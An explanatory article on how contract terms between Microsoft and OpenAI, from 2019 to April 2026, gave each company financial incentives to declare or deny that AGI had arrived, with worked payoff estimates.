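# Commercial and contractual incentives to announce or to deny that AGI has arrived

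## What is AGI, and why does it matter who says it has arrived?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several AI companies have said that they intend to build it. There is no agreed test for AGI, which does little harm for most purposes but matters more when companies write the term into contracts. From 2019 until April 2026, the agreement between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, for years its main backer, contained terms under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once AGI existed. The two companies therefore had opposing financial interests in whether a system counted as AGI.

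### The definition in OpenAI's charter

Definitions of AGI differ, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in a short survey of them. One from 1997 covers systems that rival the human brain and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, the lowest being "Emerging", for a system that matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks. OpenAI's definition has the most money connected to it. The company's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

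Whether a model does "most" economically valuable work can depend on how the work is measured. Suppose a firm employs 200 programmers at $200,000 a year and 600 warehouse workers at $40,000, so that it pays $40 million for software and $24 million for the warehouse. A model does nine-tenths of the programmers' work, and does it better than they did, but cannot run the warehouse. It has taken over $36 million of the $64 million payroll, or 56%, so it passes if work is measured in wages. It fails badly if work is measured in jobs, because it has taken over the work of only 180 of the 800 people, or 22.5%.

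Both sides have their facts right, but they disagree about what "most" measures, and the charter has no rule for that. Measuring work by its price adds another problem, because a model then looks less like AGI the cheaper it becomes. If the model does for $3.6 million what the programmers did for $36 million, its work is worth only about 11% of the total at the new prices.

The other words in the definition are just as open to interpretation. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. "Highly autonomous" might or might not fit a model whose output a programmer still checks before release. A 2026 Reuters column, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, raises practical doubts about whether anyone can measure such performance before a system is at work in the real world, what to conclude if law or ethics slow its use, and how to put an economic value on many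 jobs. In the warehouse, DeepMind's focus on non-physical tasks would include planning stock but not lifting boxes, while the 1997 wording would include both because it covers industrial operations.

The term "AGI" is vague only within limits. A chess program isn't AGI under any definition, and a system that did every job better than every person would be AGI under all of them. But the period between those two points could last for years, and throughout it an honest person could argue either that AGI had arrived or that it hadn't.

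### Triggers

A charter can define AGI loosely, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that two companies whose deal depends on knowing when AGI has arrived need something more concrete than the phrase in OpenAI's charter.

A contract or law that refers to AGI needs a workable trigger, meaning an event that starts or ends a right, a payment or a duty. When one drug company buys another, for example, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a certain treatment by a certain date. A Reuters column cites this as a trigger that leaves nothing to debate. It also gives an example of poor drafting, from early catastrophe bonds. Insurers use these bonds to pass the risk of a hurricane or an earthquake to investors, who lose money if disaster strikes. Early versions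 were unclear about what counted as a disaster, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named location.

When a contract's trigger is vague, the right to declare it met can be worth a great deal, whereas a wind gauge reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose that company A pays company B 20% of its sales until AGI arrives, that A's sales are $40 billion a year, and that A is the one entitled to announce the arrival. Suppose also that reasonable people could disagree for three years about whether AGI has arrived. A could then announce it on any day in that period, and the choice is worth up to $24 billion. B can sue, but it would have to convince a court that A's reading is wrong, which is hard when the phrase supports two readings.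 A can also stay silent if that pays better, which leaves B with no announcement to contest.

This power comes from the contract's wording and would shift if the wording changed. If B had the right to declare that AGI had arrived, it would delay for as long as it could defend doing so. If an outsider had that right, both companies would have a reason to try to influence the outsider.

OpenAI's charter also contains a loose trigger. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. As an example of when the promise would take effect, OpenAI describes a rival that is more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI would make that forecast itself, even though AGI has no agreed definition.

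### Who owns what, and who owes whom

Three commercial terms are needed to understand the companies. A licence to intellectual property (IP) is permission to use something that another party owns, in this case models, code and confidential methods. A revenue share is a fixed percentage of its sales that one company pays to another, whether or not the payer makes a profit. An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's.

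OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which unlike an ordinary company must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and appoints all of its directors. The Foundation also owned 26% of the business when the reorganisation closed, and it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the share rights at another $26.8 billion. The Foundation is therefore responsible for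 guarding the mission and would also be among those who gain the most financially if the company prospers.

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and holds nearly every kind of claim on it. Microsoft (2025), in a joint statement with OpenAI, valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it keeps a now non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. The announcement doesn't give the percentage, but the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts it at 20%. Total revenue-share payments are now capped, at $38 billion according to The Information, a technology news site. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* relays an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030.

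Microsoft is also OpenAI's supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

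In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at the start and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". OpenAI would use a large amount of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. The Information reported that the conditions could include a stock-market listing or the achievement of AGI. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explains, from the filings, that Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, but would have to buy them if there was a listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". The public version of the contract omits the definition of that event, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes AGI.

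It turned out not to matter, because Amazon had paid the full sum by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI was still unlisted. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* notes that Amazon gave no reason. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, puts Amazon's stake at about 5% of OpenAI and OpenAI's value at about $852 billion. It attributes Amazon's decision to the April renegotiation with Microsoft, which freed OpenAI to sell through Amazon's cloud.

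### Declarations, opinions, slogans and denials

People speak in different capacities when they say that AGI has or has not arrived, and headlines tend to conflate those capacities. It helps to ask what each statement would change right away.

A declaration is a formal statement that AGI exists, made to produce a contractual or legal effect. For example, under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would check the declaration. If the panel agreed, the revenue share would stop and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

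According to Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI", although people hadn't really noticed and the world hadn't changed much. OpenAI was the only company entitled to declare AGI, but Altman was giving a personal opinion, which had no contractual force. OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft carried on, and a few months later the two companies agreed to continue it through 2030.

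Marketing phrases are aimed at customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used one in September 2026 when he closed a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which are also the headline of Franzen (2026). The phrase has no definite truth conditions, because an "era" can begin before the thing it is named after arrives. A speaker can therefore generate the excitement of claiming that AGI has arrived without having to defend that claim. The phrase also could not have affected any revenue-share payments, because the April terms had already made them independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

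A denial is a statement, direct or indirect, that AGI has not arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made an indirect one in 2025. He dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking, meaning the chasing of test scores for their own sake, and proposed instead a standard of 10% annual growth in the world economy, a rate Reuters calls improbable. Anyone who adopts this standard will be denying AGI for a long time, however good the models get. Nadella may well believe it is the right standard, but it also suited Microsoft, whose rights were to last until AGI.

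The same sentence can belong to any of these categories except the last, depending on where someone says it. "We have built AGI" is an opinion when said on a podcast and a slogan when said on stage, but in a formal notice to Microsoft in November 2025 it would have started a legal process.

### Early for one, late for another

Under terms like those of October 2025, OpenAI gains billions if a model is declared AGI early and the declaration succeeds, because OpenAI then keeps the fifth of its sales that would otherwise go to Microsoft. Microsoft gains billions if the same model is declared AGI late. If this were their only incentive, each company's statements would be easy to predict and discount.

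But a single company can face pressure in both directions. For every dollar of revenue share that stopped, Microsoft would lose a dollar and get back roughly 27 cents through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, so on this count alone it should prefer delay. If investors valued a company with AGI far more highly, though, the stake could gain more than the payments were worth. An early declaration would have relieved OpenAI of the revenue share, but it would also have meant telling regulators, courts and the public that the technology it had promised to handle with special care had arrived.

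The incentives to announce or deny AGI come from four sources. Contracts change payments and licences when a specified event occurs. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to have reached AGI, or they may be scared off. Laws and a company's own public pledges can impose expensive duties on it if it admits to having a powerful system. And a bold claim attracts attention, at least until customers try the product. A speaker with an incentive to make a claim may still believe it. Altman may think OpenAI has built AGI, and Nadella may think the idea is empty, each for reasons unrelated to money. But their incentives make either remark weaker evidence than the same words from someone with no stake in the answer.

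## What did the Microsoft–OpenAI contract attach to AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first major agreement in July 2019 and revised it in 2021, 2023, October 2025 and April 2026. At first, AGI was the limit of what Microsoft could license. Under later terms, the arrival of AGI would end certain payments and rights. Since April 2026, payments between the companies have not depended on AGI.

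Outsiders know some versions of the contract much better than others. Microsoft and OpenAI summarised the October 2025 and April 2026 terms in blog posts but did not release the contracts. Only press reports describe the profit test that the companies reportedly added in 2023. The 2019 contract became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission with Microsoft's help. The contract was an exhibit when the case went to trial in spring 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial in a live blog, report that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

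### 2019: a licence that stopped short of AGI

That is the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that the charter uses "systems" and the contract uses "a system". The difference could have mattered if OpenAI had one model that beat lawyers at legal work, another that beat programmers at coding, and so on through most of the economy. Together, the models might have met the charter's definition, but Microsoft could have replied that the contract required a single system to do all of it.

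The January 2026 ruling in the Musk case (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) describes the rest of the 2019 deal. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary for the right to up to $20 billion of its profits. The companies also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and would be OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In return, it got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

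OpenAI was open about the AGI limit from the start. In its July 2019 announcement, which Willison quotes, it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI explained that it needed a great deal of capital for computing power. The obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, but that would have meant changing its focus. Licensing would let someone else build the products while OpenAI did research. (The division of labour didn't last. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was selling subscriptions by the following February.)

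OpenAI licensed technology to Microsoft because it needed money, but it excluded AGI from the licence because of its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the deal didn't contradict the company's founding philosophy, because OpenAI could decide case by case whether to license a technology and never had to. He said OpenAI was selling licences to pay for building AGI, so that it could fulfil its mission. By that reasoning, handing AGI itself to an investor would have defeated the purpose of raising the money.

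Before October 2025, OpenAI could also decide alone when the limit had been reached, according to Fortune (2025). GeekWire places that power with OpenAI's board. The contract therefore let OpenAI use a loose definition to decide whether its own obligations would shrink.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the Musk case, says Microsoft would have been cut off from future models. Willison says its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". On GeekWire's account, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on GPT-3, a language model it licensed exclusively in 2020, whereas on Willison's it would have had to withdraw them. GeekWire's account fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better, since GPT-3 would still be a pre-AGI technology after a later model qualified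 as AGI.

### 2021 and 2023: a profit test

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with a right to take out up to $12 billion. The companies also amended their agreement to widen Microsoft's rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. They kept the investment quiet until January 2023. The judge's summary of the 2021 amendment doesn't mention AGI, so the 2019 terms on AGI probably carried over.

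In the much larger January 2023 round, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion and could receive up to $60 billion in return, a cap that was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. The companies again widened Microsoft's intellectual property rights. The judge's summary of this round doesn't mention AGI either, but this time the AGI terms reportedly changed.

In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the 2023 agreement's test, known as sufficient AGI, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" as much profit as its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to take. According to the documents, that sum was about $100 billion.

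The $100 billion profit figure used to define AGI was roughly the most that OpenAI's first backers could ever collect, rather than an estimate of what AGI would be worth. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could take profits up to a limit and the nonprofit would share in what remained. Microsoft's ceilings of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to $92 billion, which is also the return that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, as GeekWire reported from the trial. The other early investors presumably account for most of the remaining $8 billion.

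These limits were generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them. The reported test would have protected Microsoft from a worse outcome, in which OpenAI left before its technology could earn enough to pay that return.

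The test looks more objective than the charter's definition, but how hard it is to meet depends a good deal on the word "ability". If OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of earning $100 billion, a forecast might be enough. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring systems to generate the money, which is a much harder test. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so if it actually had to earn $100 billion, AGI could not arrive under the contract for many years, whatever the models could do.

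The companies could also dispute a profit forecast. Suppose OpenAI had launched a model and projected a profit of $12.5 billion a year for eight years, or $100 billion in total. Microsoft could have answered that competitors would halve the annual profit after two years, leaving a total of $62.5 billion. Both figures would be predictions, so the companies would be arguing about future prices instead of the meaning of "most economically valuable work", though accountants are at least used to arguments about prices.

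The test may also have become harder to pass each year, if its target followed the investors' entitlements as they grew. Microsoft's $60 billion ceiling would have reached about $149 billion by January 2029, and its three ceilings together about $181 billion. If the contract instead set a fixed dollar amount, this growth wouldn't have affected the test. The press reports don't show which the companies chose.

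Profit alone may not have been enough. According to The Decoder, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also earn the required profit. The words "only when" in The Information's sentence make profit a necessary condition but leave open whether OpenAI had to show anything else. A program that only placed advertisements but earned $100 billion would pass a test based purely on profit and fail one that also required it to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

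In 2025 the magazine Wired reported that the contract also gave Microsoft the right to approve a finding of sufficient AGI and barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. The companies' own October 2025 summary is evidence of some restriction on pursuing AGI, because it lists as a new development that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties".

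Microsoft's right of approval is harder to reconcile with the reports that OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had been reached. The most likely explanation is that the contract contained two tests, and that OpenAI's board could declare AGI alone under the older definition but needed Microsoft's agreement for a finding based on profit. This arrangement would make sense because the profit test concerned money owed to Microsoft. Without the 2023 text, this remains an inference.

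The consequences of declaring AGI are even less clear. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Taken literally, that includes AGI, which contradicts the reports that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The source may have been describing what would happen if OpenAI made no declaration, or may have thought the profit test delayed the cut-off for so long that it made no practical difference. Most of the writers who confidently reported before October 2025 what AGI would have done to Microsoft's rights hadn't seen the contract.

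### October 2025: AGI comes inside the licence

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and it needed Microsoft's permission. According to GeekWire's account of the court filings, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, so each company could solve a problem for the other. They signed a memorandum on 11 September that Microsoft described as non-binding, gave themselves 45 days to settle the details, and closed the deal on 28 October.

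Under the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published that day, OpenAI kept the power to declare AGI, and the expert panel's role was only to verify its declaration. The terms do not mention any way for Microsoft to put the question to the panel itself, so the process would not start unless OpenAI made a declaration. Some press accounts instead describe the panel as the body that declares AGI.

The largest change was that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed OpenAI's 2019 principle of not licensing AGI and allowed Microsoft to license it for up to seven years.

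Reaching AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity. Until then, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could offer its API only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Other companies' software uses the API to send requests to OpenAI's models, so this restriction applied to every business that wanted to build those models into its products.

Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods behind the models, were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP didn't include the models' architecture, the code for running or fine-tuning them, or their weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training). Microsoft would keep its rights to all of those even after the panel verified AGI.

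As an important exception, the companies also counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP. If OpenAI had built an AGI, persuaded the panel that it was one, and used it only inside the company, Microsoft would have lost its rights to that model straight away, but if OpenAI had sold access to the model, Microsoft could have used it through 2032.

The revenue share was also to continue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. The companies gave no other end date, so on the published terms, if OpenAI never declared AGI or the panel never agreed, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft the share indefinitely.

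Finally, Microsoft could now build AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", which appear to be limits on the computing power behind them. The companies didn't publish the limits, but described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. So they wouldn't have restricted Microsoft immediately, but might have after a few more generations of models.

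These terms used three slightly different triggers. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the compute limits applied before AGI had "been declared", and the revenue share and research rights continued until the panel "verifies" AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI on 1 March 2027 and the panel had verified it on 1 September, then on a literal reading the compute limits on Microsoft would have lifted in March, while the revenue share and research rights would have continued until September. The companies could have disputed when exclusivity ended. OpenAI could have argued for March, or for the earlier day when it finished the system, and Microsoft would surely have argued for September. The contract may well be more precise than the summary.

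The companies also left out the definition of AGI. Fortune supplied one, which it attributed to OpenAI's earlier public statements, describing AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the 2019 text because a system can qualify without doing any physical work and only has to match humans rather than outperform them.

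It is also unclear what became of the $100 billion test. GeekWire notes that the restructured deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and a test based on the maximum return investors can receive doesn't work without a maximum. Unless the contract already contained a fixed dollar figure, the companies had to rewrite the test or drop it. They mentioned neither profits nor sufficient AGI in their summary, which is weak evidence that they dropped it.

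### February 2026: "unchanged"

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the two companies' agreement still stood. The companies confirmed that they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived, but they did not say what the definition was (OpenAI, 2026).

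One plausible reason the companies mentioned AGI on a day that was about Amazon is that the Amazon deal raised the value of Microsoft's rights that depended on AGI. Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which handle each request separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so any such requests from a joint project with Amazon would have to run on Azure. OpenAI also confirmed that the revenue share covered what it earned through other cloud providers. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have released OpenAI from both obligations. Anyone looking for ways the Amazon deal might upset the Microsoft one would have wanted to know whether the companies had quietly changed that trigger.

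### April 2026: "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

Two months later the companies changed the agreement anyway, in an amendment that Microsoft announced on 27 April. Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all of its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

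Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, but most observers took those last five words to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Willison qualified that conclusion with "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, was more definite that the "until AGI" condition had disappeared. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* says the clause was officially dropped, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* says only that the phrase appears to refer to it.

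The revenue share payments are now independent of technological progress, which almost certainly means that reaching AGI would no longer end them. Six months earlier, they were to last until a panel verified AGI, and reaching AGI would clearly be technological progress. The phrase has no other obvious purpose, since OpenAI's technical progress had no other known bearing on how long the payments lasted, and a contract to pay a fixed percentage of sales until 2030 wouldn't normally need such a disclaimer.

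The amendment abolished Microsoft's exclusive rights, so the arrival of AGI could no longer end them. Microsoft's licence to models and products already covered post-AGI systems under the October terms, and the new announcement attaches no AGI condition to it. The companies said they wanted certainty and greater predictability, which are hard to reconcile with a trigger that could take effect whenever OpenAI and a panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

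It is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research still depend on AGI. In October the companies had agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods would last until AGI was verified or through 2030, whichever came first. In April they announced terms for "models and products" and didn't mention research, the expert panel or the compute limits. They may have scrapped those provisions or left them unchanged. If the research provision survives, a verified declaration could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods a few years early. There is therefore good reason to say the AGI clause no longer applies to the payments and the exclusivity, but the only basis for saying so about research is that the companies didn't mention it.

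Under the published terms, only the cap could now end the payments before the close of 2030. The reported figure of $38 billion comes from one person with knowledge of the deal, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion*, 2026). If that figure and the reported 20% share are both right, the payments would stop after $190 billion of qualifying sales by OpenAI. Sales can be looked up, though the companies might still have an accounting dispute over which ones count.

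### The versions compared

| Version | Who could declare AGI | Test | What AGI would have changed | Source of the AGI terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI alone | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Later technology falls outside Microsoft's licence | Trial exhibit, OpenAI's announcement, press reports |
| March 2021 | No known change | No known change | No known change | Court's summary, with nothing on AGI |
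| January 2023 | OpenAI; Microsoft reportedly had to approve a finding of sufficient AGI | Reported addition: ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Accounts conflict | Press reports |
| 28 October 2025, reaffirmed 27 February 2026 | OpenAI, with verification by the expert panel | Not published | Exclusivity, revenue share and research IP rights end; licence to models and products continues through 2032 | Companies' summaries |
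| 27 April 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No effect on payments, and no exclusivity left to end; research IP unclear | Companies' summary |

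## What would each company have gained or lost from a declaration?

Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep more of its revenue and reduced Microsoft's share. Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models and its stake of about 27%, and OpenAI would still have had to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft also stood to gain from a declaration in some ways, and OpenAI would have faced some drawbacks.

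### The payoffs

OpenAI's gain from a verified declaration comes to:

*revenue share saved + value of the IP and exclusivity regained − legal and relationship costs*

Microsoft's result isn't simply the reverse, because it owns part of OpenAI and because a declaration would also have freed it from a restriction:

*share of OpenAI's gain + value of lifting the compute limits − revenue share lost − value of the IP and exclusivity lost − legal and relationship costs*

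Only the revenue share is easy to price. *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo) reported, while the companies were still negotiating, that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 and that OpenAI had told some shareholders to expect the percentage to fall considerably. As far as outsiders can tell, the percentage stayed the same, and OpenAI saved money through the April 2026 cap on total payments instead.

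### Illustration: one year without the revenue share

Suppose the October 2025 terms still held, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, and the expert panel verified AGI tomorrow. Over the next year, OpenAI would keep the 20% of revenue it would otherwise have owed Microsoft, or $10 billion. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover roughly $2.7 billion through the value of its shares and end up about $7.3 billion worse off. By the same reasoning, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% and appoints the directors of the company that would make the declaration, would gain about $2.6 billion.

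This is a rough calculation. Microsoft's $2.7 billion would be a gain on paper, and only if investors valued each dollar OpenAI saved at a dollar. OpenAI might also spend much of the $10 billion on computing, some of it bought from Microsoft.

OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft might not have stopped at once. The October terms spread them over a longer period, so Microsoft could still have been collecting its share of earlier sales after the panel's verdict. Prior (2026) reported in Foreign Policy Journal that, according to Microsoft's annual filing, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026. Some of that may be revenue share from past sales.

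Microsoft also used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. If those sales were $10 billion a year and a declaration ended both sets of payments, OpenAI would lose $2 billion of income, leaving it a net saving of $8 billion.

The size of Microsoft's stake matters less. New investment reduced it from 32.5% to 27%, and later funding may have reduced it again, but at 25% Microsoft would still recover $2.5 billion of the $10 billion.

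The most important omission so far is that the payments would have continued for years. The Information reported that the old terms could have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030, which implies about $675 billion of sales at a 20% revenue share. If a declaration had eliminated all of those payments, Microsoft would have lost about $98.5 billion after allowing for its 27% stake in OpenAI. To break even on the payments, it would have needed OpenAI's total value to rise by $500 billion, because 27% of $500 billion is $135 billion. That is almost 60% of OpenAI's 2026 valuation of about $852 billion.

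### What else would have changed

The other items have no published price, but it is clear which company each one favoured.

| Item in the October 2025 terms | OpenAI after a verified declaration | Microsoft after a verified declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Keeps 20% of its sales | Loses the payments, regains about 27% of them through its stake |
| API only on Azure | Can sell through any cloud | Loses customers who prefer another cloud |
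| Research IP | Keeps its methods and internal models to itself | Loses access before 2030 |
| Compute limits on Microsoft | Faces a stronger competitor | Can train larger models with OpenAI's IP |
| Licence to models and products | No change | No change through 2032 |

The API restriction was costly to OpenAI because many businesses already kept their data and software on another company's cloud. As Business Chief points out, Amazon has the largest share of the cloud market, and its customers had to go through Microsoft to use OpenAI's models.

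Research IP was valuable to Microsoft partly because Microsoft had people inside OpenAI who could use it. Nadella testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had won the right to place 20 full-time employees there. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the hearing, reports that the number would eventually grow to one for every ten OpenAI employees. OpenAI had a reason to want this arrangement to end, because it was showing its methods to a company that could use them to build competing models.

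The compute limits gave Microsoft a reason to welcome a declaration, which would have lifted them. Microsoft could then have trained models of any size with the architecture, weights and code it was still entitled to use, though without OpenAI's latest methods. If it mainly wanted to stop depending on OpenAI, this might have been very valuable.

The limits also made a failed declaration risky for OpenAI. On a literal reading of the companies' summary, the limits would have lifted before the panel gave its verdict. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the claim, Microsoft could have argued that it was free of the limits and still entitled to a fifth of OpenAI's sales. The full contract may well have ruled this out. If it didn't, OpenAI had a strong reason not to send the panel a weak case.

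### Microsoft's returns so far

Evidence from the trial and Microsoft's filings suggests that the revenue share was a minor part of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI. Nadella described three sources of return: payments for cloud computing, a share of OpenAI's revenue and the equity stake. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended only the revenue share.

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, said in a recorded deposition that Microsoft had recognised $9.5 billion of revenue from its whole relationship with OpenAI by 8 September 2025. The Verge's *Jury is here. We are now finishing a video deposition from Friday* (2026) reports that he also said to weigh this against the $13 billion investment and the cost of the computing. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior, and another $10 billion in the following three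 months, which is more than Wetter's total for the whole relationship up to September 2025.

Microsoft doesn't say how much of this is revenue share, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the details remain unclear. But OpenAI would have needed sales of about $60 billion in the year to June for a 20% share to make up even half of the $24.1 billion. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at a little over $20 billion, so most of the money must have come from something else, almost certainly computing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected this in 2019, when she wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

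Before October 2025, Microsoft had much more to lose from a declaration, because its licence didn't yet cover AGI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described the 2023 agreement as already covering AGI, but Piedmont Exedra's account of the testimony and the companies' October summary both date the change to 2025.

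A declaration in 2024, for example, could therefore have cut Microsoft off from the next generation of the models behind Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Nadella had worried about that kind of dependence for years. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* describes an internal email of April 2022 in which he feared that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft. IBM had built the personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, which made most of the money. Losing future models would have been far more serious for Microsoft than losing a fifth of OpenAI's sales, and much harder to put a price on.

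### A threat that OpenAI didn't have to carry out

OpenAI could benefit from the AGI clause without declaring AGI. Suppose OpenAI thinks a declaration has a one-in-ten chance of surviving a dispute, with $135 billion of payments at stake, and that the dispute would cost each company $5 billion in legal fees, delay and lost goodwill. Ignoring Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, OpenAI can expect to gain $13.5 billion minus $5 billion, or $8.5 billion. Microsoft can expect to lose $13.5 billion plus $5 billion, or $18.5 billion. Any concession that costs Microsoft between $8.5 billion and $18.5 billion, and is worth the same to OpenAI, is better for both companies than the dispute.

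OpenAI's threat to declare AGI would have to be believable. If the dispute would cost OpenAI $15 billion, OpenAI would expect to lose money by starting it, and Microsoft could ignore the threat. But Microsoft would first have to be sure that OpenAI's directors cared mainly about money. In November 2023 they put a very valuable business at risk by firing Altman, and they gave Microsoft almost no warning. Directors who would do that might also have declared AGI because they thought the mission required it.

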